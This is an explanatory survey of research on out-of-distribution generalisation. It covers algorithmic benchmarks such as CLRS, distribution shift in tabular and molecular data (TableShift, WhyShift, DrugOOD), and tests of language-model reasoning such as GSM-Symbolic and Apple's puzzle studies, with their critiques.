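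To test directly for shortcuts, Yang and colleagues also built six sets of training data in which some feature of the full trace always agreed with the right answer, then broke that link in the test data. In one set, the feature was a value that an inner subproblem had returned. The chain-of-thought model scored 100% on familiar data but 7.0% in the test, where it gave the planted value as its answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to the value, scored 87.3% in the test. Across all six tests, the chain-of-thought model scored at most 14.7% and the recursive model at least 86.0%.

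This shows that the model will use a perfect shortcut if the data contain one, but not that ordinary traces contain such shortcuts. The training data also fit both rules, so by Geiger and colleagues' standard of fairness, the data gave the chain-of-thought model no basis for learning the intended rule over the other. The recursive model's contexts left out the misleading information, which helped it. The recursive model also depends on training examples that show where each subproblem begins and ends.

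### How errors add up

A model that has learned the right rule can still do worse on larger problems, because it has more chances to make a mistake. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of completing L steps without an error is (1 − ε)^L. With a 1% error rate, this chance is 91% for nine steps but 37% for 100. A gradual decline in exact-match accuracy with length is therefore compatible with a model that has learned the correct rule but applies it slightly unreliably.

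In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) use this formula to explain results on four kinds of puzzle. They trained small language models on sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. The best result was on Block World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, where a fine-tuned T5 model with 60 million parameters solved 97.27% of new puzzles of the training sizes and 81.00% of larger ones. On Tower of Hanoi, whose solutions double in length with each added disk, no model solved any of the larger puzzles.

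Errors accumulating over longer solutions explain only a small part of the decline on Block World. The shortest solutions average about six moves at the familiar sizes and nine at the larger ones. At a constant error rate per move, accuracy would have fallen from 97% to about 96%. The actual drop to 81% implies that the model made roughly five times as many errors per move on the larger puzzles.

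GPT-2, another small language model, solved 21% to 25% of the familiar Block World puzzles and none of the larger ones. Mannem and colleagues attribute this to its left-to-right design, which makes it process the current state of the blocks before the goal. If they are right, putting the goal first in the input should help.

### CLRS: learning to run textbook algorithms

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) uses 30 algorithms from a standard textbook known by its authors' initials, CLRS. Twelve of them work on graphs, which are networks of connected points, and several of these find shortest paths. The rest cover sorting, searching, string matching, geometry and a few other areas. A correct algorithm works on inputs of any size, so larger inputs test whether a neural network has learned the algorithm or only regularities of the small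 training examples.

The benchmark represents every problem as a graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. In a sorting task, each number in the list becomes a node. The generator runs the algorithm itself to produce the answers. Veličković and colleagues left out problems with no known fast exact method, since correct answers for large inputs would take too long to compute. They also left out tasks with numerical answers, because the score could depend on how a network represents numbers. For shortest paths, the network therefore has to identify the connections that belong to the path rather than calculate its length.

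The examples also record the algorithm's intermediate steps, which the benchmark calls hints. Suppose four nodes have one-way connections from A to B (length 1), A to C (length 4), B to C (length 1) and C to D (length 1). The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest paths from A by repeatedly checking whether a route through a neighbour is shorter than the best one so far. The table shows the best routes found after each round if the algorithm updates all the nodes at once.

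| Round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, from A | 4, from A | no route yet |
| 2 | 1, from A | 2, from B | 5, from C |
| 3 | 1, from A | 2, from B | 3, from C |

The answer is the last step of each path: B from A, C from B and D from C. A network that learns only from final answers could get this example right by picking the shortest connection into each node. That rule fails if the connection from A to B has length 4, because the direct route from A to C is then shorter. With hints, the network must also produce the distances in every round, which the simpler rule can't do. Veličković and colleagues say such intermediate steps are typically crucial for generalising out of distribution.

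Hints don't remove the problem of size. A path through more nodes takes more rounds, up to one fewer than the number of nodes, so a network trained on small graphs has to repeat the procedure more times on larger ones than it did in training. Transformers face the same problem with parity.

The benchmark's design also limits how large the test graphs can be. It connects every node to every other, so doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the number of connections. Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) point out in *SALSA-CLRS* that the memory and running time this requires hinder the benchmark's aim of testing larger inputs. Many of the algorithms need only the connections in the graph itself, so their extension uses only those. It also adapts some of the original algorithms and adds new ones, including some that make random choices.

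*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) writes the steps of all 30 algorithms as text, so that researchers can fine-tune a language model to carry them all out. It can generate examples from any chosen distribution of inputs, which gives separate studies a common test. However, a larger graph makes the text output much longer. If the output lists every node's distance after every round, Bellman-Ford can need 12 entries for four nodes, 56 for eight and 240 for 16. A language model that fails on the larger graph may not have learned the algorithm, or it may have trouble with long text, as the chain-of-thought model did on long traces.

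## Tables and molecules: test sets cut from real records

Most of the tests so far rely on a generator that can compute the right answer to any input. Hospital records, census returns and laboratory measurements have no such generator, so the right answer is whatever actually happened. Each row of a table describes one person or thing, and each column holds one kind of fact. To build an out-of-distribution test, researchers divide the rows by a recorded attribute, such as region, year or type of insurance, then train the model on rows with some values of that attribute and test it on rows with others.

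Such a split is closer to real use than the "red square" one but gives the researcher less control. Patients who arrive through the emergency room may be simultaneously older, sicker and less well documented than other patients. The rule from input to answer may also change.

### How TableShift holds out a domain

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks built from US data on health, finance, education and politics. In each task, one attribute divides the rows into domains, and the test uses domains absent from training. The table shows eight of these tasks.

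| What the model predicts | Domain held out for the test | Shift gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | 10 of about 710 schools | −34.49 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home-equity loan | Applicants with an outside risk score below 63 | −22.58 |
| Whether a low-income person has public health insurance | People with disabilities | −14.46 |
| Whether an intensive-care patient will soon develop sepsis | Patients there for more than 47 hours | −6.05 |
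| Whether a diabetic patient will be readmitted to hospital | Patients admitted through the emergency room | −5.94 |
| Whether a child has raised levels of lead in the blood | Children from poor households | −5.12 |
| Whether a person votes in a presidential election | The southern states | −2.58 |
| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | New England | −1.25 |

The shift gap is the model's accuracy on the held-out domain minus its accuracy on new rows from the training domains. The model was trained on neither set of rows, so the gap does not include the usual difference in accuracy between memorised and new examples. The gaps in the table are for XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever did better on validation data. Both programs add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the column values. Such programs have long been a standard choice for tables.

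The readmission task has 99,493 records from 130 US hospitals and other facilities, with 21 sources of admission. Gardner and colleagues held out emergency-room admissions, which make up more than half of the records, and trained on 34,288 records from the other 20 sources. LightGBM's predictions were correct for 65.8% of new patients from those 20 sources and 59.8% of emergency patients. Across the 50,968 emergency patients in the test, that drop amounts to about 3,000 extra errors.

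Some of this loss may reflect a difference in readmission rates rather than poor generalisation. In the test data, 41.6% of patients from the familiar sources were readmitted, compared with 49.4% of emergency patients. A rule that always predicts no readmission would therefore be 58.4% accurate on the first group and 50.6% on the second, a gap of 7.8 points. LightGBM beat this rule by 7.4 points on patients from the familiar sources and by 9.2 on emergency patients, so by that comparison it was at least as useful in the new domain as in the old one.

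The task on lead in children's blood is a more extreme case. Raised levels occur in 2.9% of the children in the familiar test set and 8.0% of those from poor households. All 12 methods that Gardner and colleagues ran were 97.1% accurate on the first set and 92.0% on the second, exactly as accurate as a rule that always answers "no". The 5.1-point drop in accuracy therefore equals the rise in the share of children with raised levels, and a model with these scores may not have identified a single affected child.

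Across all 15 tasks, the change in the share of "yes" answers correlated with the size of the gap at about 0.7. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, since any model that nearly always gives the more common answer loses accuracy when that answer becomes rarer.

The gaps also don't show how often a change of domain lowers accuracy, because Gardner and colleagues selected tasks on which well-tuned models lost accuracy. Where several values of an attribute were plausible choices, they held out one that produced a large gap. For example, they chose the emergency room after trying various sources of admission. For sepsis, they first tried splitting the data by hospital, but this produced no gap, so they split it by length of stay instead.

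### Did robustness methods help?

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, many designed to cope with new domains. Group DRO, for example, concentrates training on whichever group of examples the model currently handles worst. IRM trains the model to rely on features whose relation to the answer is the same in every training domain, and CORAL makes the network's internal representations of different domains more alike. The researchers chose each method's settings using validation data from the training domains.

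No method consistently outperformed the tree-based models. Gardner and colleagues found weak evidence that some robustness methods reduced the accuracy gap, but they did so by lowering accuracy on familiar data rather than raising it on the new domain.

Even this weak evidence mostly disappears when the methods are compared on the same tasks. In the published averages, the gap is 7.1 points for an ordinary neural network and 4.1 for the same kind of network trained with Group DRO. But Group DRO's average leaves out the task on students' answers, which has the largest gap. That task has about 700 training schools, which made such methods impractical to run. The table averages the published scores over the nine tasks that all five methods completed.

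| Method | Familiar domains | Held-out domain | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4% | 77.7% | 4.7 |
| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | 5.1 |

On these nine tasks, none of the three robustness methods had a smaller drop than the ordinary network, and CatBoost did best in every column. More generally, models that were more accurate on familiar rows tended to be more accurate on held-out ones.

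### Dividing a drop into two parts

A shift gap doesn't show whether the inputs changed (covariate shift) or the rule linking inputs to answers did (concept shift). *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a benchmark built to separate the two. The paper uses DISDE, a method that compares the source (where the model was trained) and the target (where it is tested) on a mix of inputs found in both.

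Let p(x) be how common an input is in the source and q(x) how common it is in the target. In the shared mix, its frequency is proportional to

p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only if the input is common in both places.

Suppose a model predicts income from a person's job. In the source, 80% of workers have office jobs and 20% have farm jobs. In the target, these shares are reversed. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.16 for both jobs, so the shared mix is half office workers and half farm workers. The model is wrong about 10% of office workers and 20% of farm workers in the source, and about 20% and 30% in the target. The total error rises from 12% to 28% in three steps.

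| Workers | Rule from job to income | Error | Rise (points) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source mix (80% office) | Source | 12% | – | – |
| Shared mix (50% office) | Source | 15% | 3 | Inputs |
| Shared mix (50% office) | Target | 25% | 10 | Rule |
| Target mix (20% office) | Target | 28% | 3 | Inputs |

Changes in the inputs account for 6 of the 16 points, and the change in the rule accounts for the other 10. Real tables with many columns have few identical rows, so this kind of counting doesn't work on them. Liu and colleagues instead trained a second model to guess which place a row came from. A row that could plausibly come from either place gets a high weight in the shared mix, and one that clearly belongs to a single place gets almost none. The method can therefore compare the two rules only for kinds of people found in both places. It also requires the right answers for some rows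 from the target.

WhyShift uses five tables of census and traffic data. Liu and colleagues describe seven pairs of source and target in detail.

| What the model predicts | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Whether a person moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
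| Whether a taxi ride takes over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Whether a road accident is severe | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially by altering the mix of ages, because the natural shifts in their data came mostly from changes in the rule and they wanted one that came from the inputs alone. Among 169 pairs with a drop of more than eight points, they attribute most of the drop to the rule in 80% of cases in one passage and 87.2% in another. The team's 2025 revision of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers eight tables and 45 methods. The team again found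 that changes in the rule were the most common kind of shift, and that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

Gardner and colleagues had tentatively suggested the opposite for TableShift, namely that changes in the inputs explain most of the gaps that remain after accounting for how often each answer occurs. But their measure of concept shift compares a network's internal activations in the two domains. These activations depend only on the inputs, so the measure can't detect when identical rows have different answers. WhyShift's evidence is stronger, although it covers only economic and traffic data.

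### Why more training data can't repair a changed rule

In a group of people whose rows are identical in every input column, 70% might earn more than $50,000 in California but only 30% in Puerto Rico. A model trained on Californian data should answer "yes" for this group, which would be right 70% of the time in California and 30% of the time in Puerto Rico. Another million Californian rows would only confirm the 70%, because they contain no information about the Puerto Rican figure. Answering "no" would be better in Puerto Rico but worse in California, so no single answer is best in both places.

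Failure under concept shift differs from failure on SCAN or COGS. On those benchmarks the rule stays the same and, under some reasonable assumptions, the training examples are sufficient to learn it, so researchers usually ask why a network didn't. Under concept shift the rule changes, and even a perfect learner would fail because the training data do not contain the new rule.

Extra information can help, though. Liu and colleagues found that the people for whom the Californian and Puerto Rican rules differed most were mainly college-educated and worked in fields such as business, law and education. They suspected that language was involved, since these jobs depend on communication and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish. The income table had no column for language, so they added one for English proficiency from the census data. The drop in accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1.

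Like the marker "reversed" in the coloured-shape phrases, this column turns a change in the rule into a change in the inputs. It presumably worked because California also has residents who speak little English, so a model trained there could learn how language relates to income. The same column made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota. Whoever chooses the column therefore has to know, or guess, how the target differs from the source.

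Adding a little data from the target also improved accuracy, and 250 Puerto Rican rows from the group with the largest differences helped more than 250 random ones.

When only the inputs change, assumptions or knowledge from outside the training rows can sometimes help a model. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed connected regions from the middle of 40 datasets and tested models on them, leaving the rule that links inputs to outputs unchanged. Their own model, which adds up smooth curves for single columns and pairs of columns, lost less accuracy than LightGBM. A smooth curve can continue sensibly across a gap in the data, whereas LightGBM's decision trees predict in flat steps. They compared their model with only one other, and smoothness would not help if the rule had changed.

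In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) used a language model to supply knowledge missing from training data. They removed certain groups or ranges of values from the training rows of 15 tables and tested on the full population. To estimate how a column such as age affects the outcome, they gave the language model sentences ending in "the impact of age on the outcome is" and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. They averaged the results over many wordings to get a starting estimate for a simple statistical model, then adjusted it using the training rows. This recovered 42% of the lost performance on average. It is unclear how much of that depended on the language model's familiarity with the data, since 14 of the tables are public and may be in its pretraining data. The researchers included a private set of 508 cancer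 patients partly for this reason.

### Tabular foundation models

Newer models for tables, called tabular foundation models, work rather like the network that Lake and Baroni trained on many small languages. They are pretrained on a huge number of different tables. To use one on a new table, a researcher gives it the training rows with their answers, followed by the rows to predict, and the model predicts the missing answers without changing its parameters. Many of the pretraining tables are synthetic. A program makes up a network of causes and effects, then generates rows from it.

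In July 2026, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: home-equity loans, lead in children's blood, and voting (*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*). They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Always answering "no" also scores 0.5, however rare the "yes" cases are, so ROC-AUC avoids the problem with accuracy on the lead task.

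Performance fell under all three shifts, by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest drop for lead and the smallest for voting. Loza and colleagues say that every model got worse on every task, but their chart of the gaps includes some negative values, so there were probably a few exceptions. These drops aren't comparable with the 22.58 points that a tree model lost on the loan task, which used a different measure. A model can still rank borrowers fairly well in a group where far more of them default, even as its yes-or-no answers become much less accurate.

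| Pretraining data, as classified by Loza and colleagues | Models | Average drop in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real tables | Four versions of TabPFN, TabFM | 0.019 |
| Mixed | Mitra | 0.015 |
| Synthetic tables | TabICL, TabICLv2, LimiX | 0.012 |

Loza and colleagues conclude that pretraining on real data doesn't make a model more robust. The models they class as pretrained on real data scored somewhat higher on the new domains, but only because they had started from higher scores on familiar data. That classification is doubtful, because they describe TabFM as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, and other researchers say the second version of TabPFN was also trained on synthetic data. The averages also cover different tasks, since TabFM and LimiX needed too much computation to run on the voting data, where the drops were smallest. The study is therefore weak evidence about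 the effect of real and synthetic pretraining, though it does provide good evidence that these models remain vulnerable to shift.

In *LimiX* (2025), a team from the company Stable AI and Tsinghua University had given a more favourable account of its own model, reporting "consistent gains" over competing models on several kinds of task, including out-of-distribution prediction. That claim compares LimiX with other models, whereas Loza and colleagues mainly measured how far each model fell from its own score on familiar data. A model can outperform its competitors on shifted data and still lose a good deal of accuracy there.

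The two accounts conflict on one point, because LimiX did worse than most of the other models on the new domains of both the loan and lead tasks. The test may have put LimiX at a disadvantage, since it needed so much memory that Loza and colleagues gave it only a sample of the 11,807 training rows for the lead task, even on a processor with 47 gigabytes. Two tasks are too few to overturn results from a much larger set of benchmarks, but this is the only independent test described here that compares LimiX, TabPFN and TabICL under shift, and it does not support the developers' claim.

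### Splitting molecules by skeleton or by property

A molecule is a structured input made of atoms joined by bonds. Chemists' records of molecules, like a hospital's admissions, are not a random sample, because chemists who find a promising compound tend to make dozens of variants of it. A random split puts some variants in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can do well by recognising molecules similar to those it was trained on.

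A scaffold split prevents this by grouping molecules by their skeleton, or scaffold, which consists of the rings and the links between them, without the side chains. Aspirin and paracetamol both reduce to a single ring of six carbon atoms, so they go on the same side of the split. Caffeine, with two fused rings, may go on the other. The model is then tested on skeletons that were not in its training data.

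A new scaffold can be very similar to an old one. Replacing one carbon atom in benzene's ring with nitrogen makes pyridine, which counts as a separate scaffold. A scaffold split can therefore put very similar molecules in the training and test sets, and its difficulty depends on which scaffolds happen to be in the test set.

DrugOOD, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea to predicting how strongly a compound binds to a protein. It draws on ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory measurements, and can divide the data by scaffold, number of atoms or assay (the experiment that produced a measurement). In their tests, models performed substantially worse on new domains than on familiar ones.

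Splitting by scaffold or size mainly changes the inputs, since the chemistry of binding is the same for every molecule. Splitting by assay can also change the rule that relates a molecule to its measured result, because two laboratories may test the same compound under different conditions and get different results. A model given only the molecule can't predict that difference, just as an income model without a language column can't distinguish California from Puerto Rico.

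Data can also be split by the value that the model has to predict. If the task is to predict density, for instance, the training set contains molecules of ordinary density and the test set those with unusually high or low values. This matches the aim of much chemical research, which is to find a molecule better in some respect than any known one. As in length generalisation, the right answers lie outside the range seen in training. Some methods can't succeed at all. A standard random forest, for example, averages the values of training examples, so it can never predict a value higher than the highest one it trained on.

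Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues used splits of this kind in *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark of molecular property prediction. No model did well on every task, and even the best model's average error was about three times as large on the extreme molecules as on familiar ones. Chemical foundation models, which are pretrained on large collections of molecules, did not extrapolate well either.

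## GSM-Symbolic and generated puzzles: testing models whose training data are unknown

Outsiders rarely know what a large language model was trained on, so they can't say which test questions are out of distribution for it. Popular benchmarks are especially hard to judge because copies of their questions and answers circulate on the web and may have ended up in the training text, a problem called contamination. Researchers can still look for signs of contamination by generating new variants of public questions that need the same reasoning and checking whether the model's score falls.

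### One template

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied this method to GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school-level word problems. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers and generated 50 versions of each.

One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. If p is the first price, q the second, m the minute at which the price changes and t the length of the call, the answer is

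m · p + (t − m) · q

which here is 6 + 25 = $31. With prices of $0.80 and $0.40, a change after 15 minutes and a 40-minute call, the same formula gives 12 + 10 = $22. A template also needs conditions that keep the question sensible. In this one, the call has to last longer than the first period, and many templates require a whole number as the answer.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the number of clauses in the question. Without the price change, the 60-minute call costs $36. With that change and a further drop to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, it costs $24. Adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 reduces the cost to $18.

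GSM-Symbolic also introduces GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with an added clause that looks relevant but does not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

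### The scores of 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, five of which appear in the table.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
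| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Accuracy stayed close to the original when only the names changed and fell more when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain the drops. They also proposed a much stronger hypothesis, that current language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

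A lower score on variants doesn't show that a model can't reason. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 35 of the 100 original questions and can work out 80% of all others. It will score about 35 + 52 = 87 on the originals and 80 on the variants, which is close to the first row of the table. The fall shows that the published score was seven points too high, but the model still solves four out of five new questions.

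Even the weaker conclusion holds only if the variants are as hard as the originals and the gap is larger than chance would produce. A steady score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the GSM-Symbolic templates are public and a developer could train a model on thousands of variants.

### How much of the drop is real

The statistical objections concern the second column of scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's original score as exact and tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that both scores are samples and that the test should allow for this, since a score of 87 on 100 questions could easily have been several points higher or lower with other questions. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they reject the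 assumptions. They argue that anyone who truly understands a question will solve every renamed version of it, so any variation is a bad sign. Gemma2-9b sometimes failed on a renamed version of a question it had solved, which is better evidence of fragility than the average drop. However, judging models this way means treating every careless slip as a lack of understanding, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test how often people slip.

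Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty and estimates how much the odds of a right answer change when the question is a variant. The change was significant for only eight of the 20 models. With no real effect, about one in 20 would be expected to pass the same threshold, so the drop is probably not pure chance.

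The drop in accuracy may partly come from arithmetic, however. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. The kiwi question, with 44 and 58 kiwis, scores 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4, and would score 5.4 with 440 and 580. After allowing for this measure, half of the remaining cases were no longer statistically significant. Larger numbers would also explain why changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, which had looked like a sign of memorised answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged that the variants used slightly wider ranges of numbers but thought this harmless, because 98.3% of the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote for the variants were correct, compared with 98.9% for the originals.

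The wording of the eight solved examples in each prompt also mattered. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions in four other styles, two of them as Python code, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop in any style. With only 100 templates, the tests could easily miss a small real drop, but there is now little support for the claim that all models lost accuracy because they can't reason.

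These objections don't apply to the columns for added clauses, which Długosz and colleagues left out. The falls there are far too large to be chance, but they have other possible explanations. Extra clauses make a question harder, so we should expect some fall. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause slightly improved its score on new questions of that kind but lowered its score on questions with two. Similarly, training on short SCAN commands did little to improve performance on long ones.

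The irrelevant clauses sometimes change the apparent meaning of a question. In one problem, the task is to find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think it was meant to count. Errors on the kiwi question are harder to excuse, because the smaller kiwis still count towards the total.

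All these scores are from models of 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o's score barely changed when the names and numbers were replaced, so replacing them is unlikely to reveal a weakness in stronger models. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) translated the templates into 15 languages and tested open models, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. Accuracy depended strongly on the language, even though translation doesn't change the mathematics of a question. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. The gap between languages with a lot of text on the web and languages with little was smaller for larger models and for models that reasoned at length.

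Enevoldsen and colleagues also corrected the templates. When Claude Opus 4.8 got a question wrong, they checked whether the question was at fault. In one question, about how much more likely one outcome of a dice game was than another, it was unclear whether the answer should be a ratio or a difference. Models may therefore have lost some points in 2024 because of faulty questions.

### Apple's puzzles of rising size

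Another way to get new test items is to enlarge a puzzle without changing its rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this to test reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The team, also at Apple like the GSM-Symbolic team, used four puzzles and checked every move with a simulator.

In the best known of the puzzles, Tower of Hanoi, the solver has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of red and blue checkers, rearranging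 stacks of blocks (Blocks World), and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present (River Crossing).

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but began to fail at about eight. The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the size where scores fell close to zero, though the models usually had plenty of their 64,000-token limit left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

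### Which objections hold

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which the AI model Claude Opus wrote. It correctly points out that some of Apple's River Crossing tests had no solution, because they had six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat with k places is enough if k is at least four or if there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. With three places, the limit is five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the larger cases, though they describe the problem as a shift in the puzzle's structure. Their result for smaller cases stands, since most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

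The objection about output limits holds only for the tallest towers. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 8 disks need about 2,550 tokens, 12 need about 41,000, and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Apple's revised paper therefore stops at 12. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests instead that models cut their answers short, as one did when it wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

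That can't explain an illegal move in the middle of a list. In Apple's eight-disk tests, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports a similar case in which the small model Qwen3-4B gave 22 correct moves on a seven-disk tower and then an illegal one, placing disk 5 on top of disk 3. It gave more illegal moves and marked the puzzle as solved at move 63, although a solution needs 127.

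Output limits do distort other tests. In *FindStatBench*, Dan (2026) asked 11 models to write short programs from mathematical descriptions. With a limit of 1,600 tokens, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave no visible answer in 36% of cases because its hidden reasoning had used all the tokens. Raising the limit for GPT-5.4-mini recovered 567 of 671 missing programs. Only 62 of those solved their task completely, so the limit had removed mostly wrong answers.

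Lawsen also argues that small risks of error add up over a long answer. Apple responded by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, and the collapse remained. This doesn't answer the objection, because the most probable token can still be wrong. The sizes at which models failed are better evidence against it. If every move carried the same risk, a typical first error at move 40 would imply a risk of about 1.7% per move, and a model would solve only about 58% of five-disk towers. Claude solved nearly all of them, so the error rate per move must rise with the number of disks, as it did for small models on Block World.

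The exact point of collapse means little, however. On Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero, but not until 30 blocks with ordinary random sampling. The prompt also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, though the simulator accepted either. Nobody has measured how much asking for the shortest solution affected the results.

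The most interesting objection is that a model may be able to state the procedure even if it fails to write out every move. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves a 15-disk tower, and reports very high accuracy with answers of under 5,000 tokens, though from too few trials for firm statistics. The models could have recalled these programs, since programs for Tower of Hanoi are common on the web. But Apple had also found that supplying the procedure made no difference, which supports the conclusion that these models could state the method but couldn't reliably carry out the moves. A program is enough for anyone who just wants the puzzle solved. Apple excluded programs because it was studying whether models could carry out the steps, and its results on that question remain valid for solvable puzzles of moderate size, at least for models of early 2025.

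### Correct steps and a wrong answer

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, tested more directly whether models execute logical steps correctly. They gave models a table defining an operator, which takes two true-or-false values and returns one, and asked for the result of a chain of steps using that operator. The invented operator TARN, for example, returns True only if both inputs are False. In (False TARN False) TARN True, the first step gives True and the second gives False. Chains had one to ten steps, with 50 problems for each operator and length. The nine operators were four familiar ones, such as AND, four with invented names, and ZENT, which is XOR (true if exactly one input is true) under a new name.

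A new name alone had little effect on accuracy. On five-step chains, none of the five models differed significantly between XOR and ZENT, which is XOR renamed. At eight steps, Llama 3.1 70B scored 94.5% on familiar operators, 96% on ZENT and 66.5% on the operators with other invented names. Rao and colleagues attribute the lower score to unfamiliar logic. But those operators are also known functions with new names (TARN is NOR). They were not tested under their usual names, so the functions themselves may simply be harder.

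Longer problems were sometimes easier. GPT-4o got 36% of two-step TARN chains right and 98% of three-step ones. It answered the two-step chains in about five tokens but wrote out its working at length for the three-step ones. Telling it to look up each step in the table raised its two-step score by 62 percentage points. A test that used only two-step chains would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

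The finding in the paper's title comes from tests of Claude Sonnet 4 on seven-step chains. The model made 31 errors in 450 problems, and in all 31 the written steps were correct but the stated answer was wrong. In a second set of 300 problems it made 34 errors, each time working out True at the last step and then answering False. When the same model was asked in a new conversation what value the last step of each of the 31 chains produced, it answered correctly every time. When it was instructed to look up every step, it made no errors on the set of 300 problems.

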